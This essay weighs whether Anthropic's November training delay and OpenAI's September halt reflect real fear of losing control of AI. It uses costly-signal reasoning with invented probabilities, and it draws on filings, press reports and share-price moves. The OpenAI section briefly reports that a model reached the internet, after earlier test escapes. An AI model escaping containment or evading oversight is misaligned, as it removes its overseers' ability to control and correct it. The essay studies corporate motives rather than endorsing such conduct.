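Amodei and Altman say they want new limits because people could lose control of AI, and both have held back work at their own companies. Although this suggests that they mean it, a leader who says he fears losing control may delay a model for another reason, and he may not know himself which reason mattered most.

### Other reasons to delay

Each of the usual alternatives predicts something that fear of losing control does not:

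| Other reason | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Work resumes once the weights are secure, even if alignment has not improved |
| Legal liability | The company restricts models that could soon harm somebody, but doesn't put off training a new one |
| Shortage of computing power | Work resumes when new chips arrive |
| A model that was not good enough | The company puts more people on improving its abilities |
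| Publicity | The company announces the delay promptly and chooses measures that are easy to notice and cheap |
| A coming share sale | The timing follows the sale, and the caution fades afterwards |

If fear of losing control drives a leader's decisions, we would expect the leader to limit what staff do with a model even when no customer is affected, make sacrifices that outsiders never see, and keep work stopped until people can monitor the model better. We would also expect the leader to use the pause to build better controls. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in September that the companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls and needed to spend their pauses building them.

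### Why a costly act says more than a warning

Economists call an act a costly signal if it is not worth doing for someone who doesn't hold the belief it expresses. Halting development can signal that a leader thinks his system is dangerous, because a leader who thought it was safe would lose time without expecting any gain in safety.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader is equally likely to fear losing control or not. Of the leaders who do fear it, 90% would give a public warning, and so would 60% of the others, because warnings are cheap and attract attention. If he gives one, the chance that he is a believer is

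(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

A costly halt, which 40% of believers and only 10% of others would order, tells us more:

| What the leader does | Believers who would | Others who would | Chance that he is a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Does not warn | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Orders a costly halt | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Does not halt | 60% | 90% | 40% |

If a leader both warns about losing control and halts, the chance that he believes in the danger is between 80% and 86%, depending on whether a leader who halts would have warned anyway. A leader who keeps going may still be a believer, since most believers in this example also keep going, perhaps because they expect their rivals to.

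A leader who holds the belief may still have halted for another reason. Of every 100 believers, 40 halt. If 10% of leaders would halt without any fear, then 10 of those 40 would probably have halted anyway, and the belief made the difference for the other 30, or 75%. After a costly halt, there is an 80% chance that the leader is a believer, so the chance that he is a believer and that his belief moved the decision is 80% × 75%, or 60%.

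### Anthropic's November delay

Critics doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice, or that anyone can confirm it. No outsider saw the original date, and the prospectus disclosed the delay on October 26, five weeks before Amodei announced it.

The earlier disclosure helps rule out some explanations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes rumours in late November that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, a statement by critics that it was not a safe AI lab, and a protest by more than 100 people outside its offices on the day of the listing. These may have affected what Amodei wrote on November 30, but they can't have caused a delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in October.

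Theft is the best-supported alternative explanation for the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the prospectus gave it as the reason. Amodei may have added alignment later to make the delay sound nobler. Or the lawyers may have left alignment out of the prospectus, since, as Mowshowitz reads it, the document plays down the danger from AI in general.

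A shortage of computing power also fits the dates closely. Anthropic expected SpaceX to finish delivering its rented computing power in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and it moved the training run from November to January. That may be a coincidence, and Anthropic has other suppliers. A shortage will look like a stronger explanation if training begins as soon as the chips are running and Anthropic publishes nothing about what its safety work achieved.

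The argument that publicity or the share sale was the motive rests mainly on timing. Tech Trenches points out that each of Anthropic's warnings this year came close to a product launch or a financing event, but admits that this doesn't prove anyone timed them. The pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic has so many of these events. If a company has one every 30 days, about two-thirds of all dates fall within ten days of one.

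Before the share sale on November 19, Anthropic told investors that the delay was a risk. It published the essay praising the delay as a precaution after the sale. Someone using the delay to help sell shares would have published the essay first. However, a good reputation was still worth money to existing shareholders when the essay appeared, because they could not sell most of their shares straight away. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that up to 303 million restricted shares and other securities could go on sale from December 15.

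Some of the evidence on the other side is hard to explain without a fear of losing control. Anthropic moved staff from its pre-training and reinforcement learning teams to indefinite work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards, as well as security. Nolan reports that more than 100 people are now being moved, including several senior leaders. A company worried only about theft would not need so many people on alignment, and a company with a disappointing model would want those staff to keep working on models. The 14-day wait doesn't protect the weights from theft either, though it is a small sacrifice.

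Delaying a model can also be expensive for Anthropic. More than 80% of its revenue in the last quarter before the prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In an earlier draft of the prospectus, the company said it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or roughly $8 billion every six weeks. A late model would put only part of that revenue at risk, but that would still be a lot of money to risk for publicity.

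Mowshowitz partly accepts Amodei's claim that Anthropic makes sacrifices for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice for reasons outsiders can't easily see. A record of sacrifices therefore makes Amodei's account more believable, but doesn't show whether it is true of any one decision.

A leader's requests to governments are another check on what he believes. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argued that it was inconsistent for Amodei to expect powerful AI within one or two years and ask only for transparency laws as a start. He has since asked for much more, including government power to block models. But in October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a milder draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would let only the Commerce Department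 ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Trenches trusts this draft over Amodei's essay because Anthropic didn't write it for the public. That is a fair point, but a draft bill also reflects what its drafters think Congress will pass, and this one came before the Democrats won the elections.

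Fear of losing control probably contributed to the November measures, but it is hard to say that it caused the delay. If 25% of unworried leaders in the example would also have postponed the run, to prevent theft or wait for chips, the chance that the leader is a believer falls from 80% to 62%, and the chance that his belief moved the decision falls from 60% to 23%.

### What the shares can and can't tell us

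Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% at the open on November 30, the figure used in early reports. According to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, they closed up 15.9% at $106.45, their highest close since the listing, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. If investors reward a delay, it isn't a costly signal. Each founder kept roughly 240 million shares and so gained about $3.5 billion on paper that day.

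But the delay may have had little to do with the rise. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, and funds that copy an index must buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investor guide, also mentions talk of strong November revenue and reports that Anthropic was about to publish research on the security of encryption. Technology shares rose generally, and some investors were looking for a bargain after Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price the week before.

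The timing supports these explanations. The shares had already climbed 24% between their low on November 25 and the close on November 27. On the morning of the announcement, 14 minutes before Axios first reported the delay, EconoTimes reported that they were up another 3% in premarket trading. They were still rising on December 3, when they closed at $121.04, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

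Index buying is not a complete explanation either. MSCI had announced the change well in advance, so traders could have bought early. Joining an index also doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100, according to Reuters' *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Investors may have liked the delay, perhaps because they thought a careful company would have less trouble with regulators. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), another German article for investors, sensibly concludes that outsiders can't tell which factor mattered most.

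The rise in Anthropic's share price matters less than it seems to for judging Amodei's motives, because the test of a costly signal is whether the leader expected to lose something by it when he decided. Anthropic made this decision by October 26, before its shares were trading, and warned investors that such delays could reduce its revenue. The rise may matter more for judging the next delay, because if chief executives learn that investors like delays, more of those who don't fear losing control of AI will order them.

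The LessWrong short story *Anthropic's Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* imagines a much clearer case, in which Anthropic's pause freezes trading in its shares, puts its listing on hold indefinitely and wipes out an estimated 50% to 70% of its value. A pause that costly would be hard to mistake for publicity, but a leader may decide not to pause if being believed means losing half the company's value.

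### OpenAI's September halt

OpenAI stopped its most capable models on September 20 after one of them reached the internet. Most leaders would stop for a while after that, whatever they believed about losing control, so the halt is weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders believe than one without an incident would be. If 90% of leaders who believe they could lose control and 60% of those who don't would have done the same, the halt is no better evidence than a warning.

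We can learn more from how OpenAI handled the halt. In early July its staff closed one hole and restarted the tests within two days, but in September they took 11 days and searched for further ways out. OpenAI had evidently come to see an escape as more than the result of a single faulty setting. But after the Hugging Face incident it also faced more legal risk and much more attention, so a change in its leaders' beliefs is only one possible reason for the difference.

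A shortage of computing power is a weak explanation for the halt, because a company short of it would not want to stop using the chips it had. So is an upcoming share sale, because Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI plans to put off its listing until 2027. Concern about publicity is harder to rule out. Days before the escape, Altman had written that pacing has significant costs but "will be well worth this cost", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). He may have halted the work because he believed this, or because continuing would have embarrassed him.

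### Which sources are hardest to fake

Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from people with a reason to look good. Some kinds of evidence are harder to fake than others, and this is roughly the order, from hardest to easiest:

| Source | What discourages faking | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn testimony | Lying is a crime, and opposing lawyers ask questions | People forget, and remember their own motives kindly |
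| Securities filings | Investors can sue over false statements | Lawyers write them, and they need not give every motive |
| Internal messages disclosed in court | The writers usually didn't expect outsiders to read them | Each side picks the messages that help it |
| Outside investigations | The investigators have their own reputations to protect | The company controls what they see and may redact it |
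| Essays | Readers can compare them with what the leader does later | Giving a flattering reason carries no penalty |
| Posts on social media | Very little | They are short, and often written to win an argument |

Private messages can be better evidence of a motive than sources that are harder to fake. Musk's old emails, for instance, are better evidence of why he helped found OpenAI than his 2026 testimony. Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence that the company postponed a training run, but private messages between Amodei and his research chiefs would be better evidence of why.

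### The records that would settle a case

To find out whether fear of losing control moved a decision, an investigator would want:

- a dated training plan that an outsider saw before the company changed it
- delivery dates for chips, and logs of what the company used them for
- minutes and messages from the people who decided, including the options they rejected
- the conditions for resuming work, written down before the work stopped
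- the share of staff and computing power spent on safety before and after

Anthropic reported that 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety, according to The Indian Express. If it also published the share for December, outsiders could see whether the delay had changed its priorities.

Some people outside management can probably see more. METR's evaluators were inside Anthropic until October 29, three days after the prospectus came out, so they may have been able to see the original schedule. Tech Trenches, however, says no outsider saw it. Anthropic's directors can ask for the minutes and plans. SpaceX should know when it delivered its chips, but it is a competitor. Courts and securities regulators could demand internal documents if they had a reason to investigate. None of them has publicly confirmed the original date or the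 reasons for changing it.

Anthropic could fix part of this problem with little effort. Before its next decision, it could give its embedded evaluators a dated training schedule and its conditions for going ahead. It could then let them publish whether the training date changed and whether the company had met those conditions when training began.
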